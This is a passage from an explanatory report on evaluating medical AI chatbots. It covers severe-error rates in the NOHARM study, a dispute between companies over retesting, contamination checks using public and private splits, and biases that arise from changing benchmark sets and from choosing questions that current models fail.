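The four clinical tools in the main comparison came from OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, gives the ranges for the two groups.

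| Group | Cases with a potentially severe error |
|---|---|
| Four clinical tools | 2.9% to 5.4% |
| General models | 8.9% to 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

The clinical tools did better than the general models, whereas the general models did better on the 100 hospital queries in the *Nature Medicine* study. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Some of these may reflect strict grading, because the judge models often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often patients would be harmed.

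### The dispute over retesting

Not all clinical AI companies offered automated access at first. According to Palmer, the researchers typed 100 cases into the products by hand and told each company its results. One company said it had been updating its system during the test and asked the researchers to repeat it. The paper reports both results without naming the company.

Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, reports that OpenEvidence disputed Doximity's score. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, argued that a rigorous study wouldn't let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for "re-tests".

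He has a point, since a company can store questions researchers type into its product, have its own doctors answer them, and adjust the product before the next test. But this concern applies to every product the researchers tested by hand, because the later automated test used the same 100 cases and their variants. Every product tested both ways scored higher in the automated test. The companies may have improved their products in the meantime, the automated versions may have worked better, or exposure to the cases may have helped.

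The repeat that Wu and colleagues describe was part of the exploratory manual test. Their main results come from the automated test, for which they asked the clinical companies to provide connections that wouldn't store data.

The companies also promoted the results selectively. In *Independent benchmark* (2026), AMBOSS claimed first place, with an F1 of 86.15% and a severe-error rate of 2.9%. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, emphasised Doximity's lead over OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence (2026) instead promoted a trial within the study in which physicians who could use any resource chose its product for 22.3% of their responses. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe-error rates among the four clinical tools. OpenEvidence and Doximity were suing each other at the time, and Hughes (2026)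 reports in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that they settled in October.

### What can outsiders check?

Researchers found the errors in MedQA's answer key because they could read the questions. A private benchmark could contain as many errors without anyone outside the team noticing. Wu and colleagues compromised by publishing 30% of NOHARM and keeping 70% private, so outsiders can at least check a sample.

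The split also helps to detect contamination. The team gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the answers to the public cases and trained a small MedGemma model on them. Both then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models being evaluated showed this gap, which is good evidence that they hadn't memorised the public cases. But the comparison wouldn't detect contamination if a company had stored both parts, because its model could do well on both.

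Private questions don't stay entirely private during a test. The *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the project page of ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, says it sends each case to an address supplied by the model's developer. The researchers don't send the answers, but they have to trust the developer not to keep the questions. They can avoid this risk with open models by running them on their own computers.

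MedHELM, a suite of medical benchmarks from Stanford, combines public datasets with restricted ones. Researchers can apply for access to some of the restricted datasets under a data-use agreement. Others are closed to outsiders and draw on real patient records, which privacy rules usually keep off the web. MedHELM can therefore test how models handle real records that are less likely to be in their training data.

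Most researchers can repeat only part of the MedHELM evaluation because some of its datasets aren't public. A score on the public datasets isn't comparable with a score on the whole suite, so a useful report lists the datasets included.

### Comparing scores from different sets

When a benchmark's questions change, a model's score can rise or fall even if the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues' private version of LiveClin, which they run with new cases each month, shows this clearly.

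| Model | First half of 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 36.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 35.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3% | 28.7% | 26.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 15.6% | 16.9% | 14.2% |

All nine models in the full comparison scored 2.5 to 2.8 points lower in August than in July. The August cases were probably harder, although the drops are surprisingly similar for models with such different scores. A new model tested only in August and compared with GPT-5's July score would look almost 3 points worse than it should.

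The solution is to run older models again on each new set and compare models only within that set. LiveClin's update plan includes this, but it adds cost and becomes impossible once a company withdraws an old model. Keeping the same few private questions in every set would also help link scores across sets, but those questions could leak through repeated use.

### Choosing questions that current models fail

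New benchmarks often favour questions that current models get wrong, which leaves more room for improvement but distorts comparisons. Suppose two equally good models each miss 200 of 1,000 questions, 100 of them in common. If a team builds a benchmark from the 200 questions the first model missed, that model will score 0% and the second 50%.

If the second model came out a year later, its score would look like major progress. MedXpertQA's filtering had a milder version of this problem, and so did HealthBench Professional's preference for conversations that OpenAI's models had handled badly.

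Developers can reduce the bias by filtering questions with models they won't rank, or by judging difficulty from human results. NOHARM's physicians chose cases for their detail and clinical significance, not because a particular model had answered them incorrectly.
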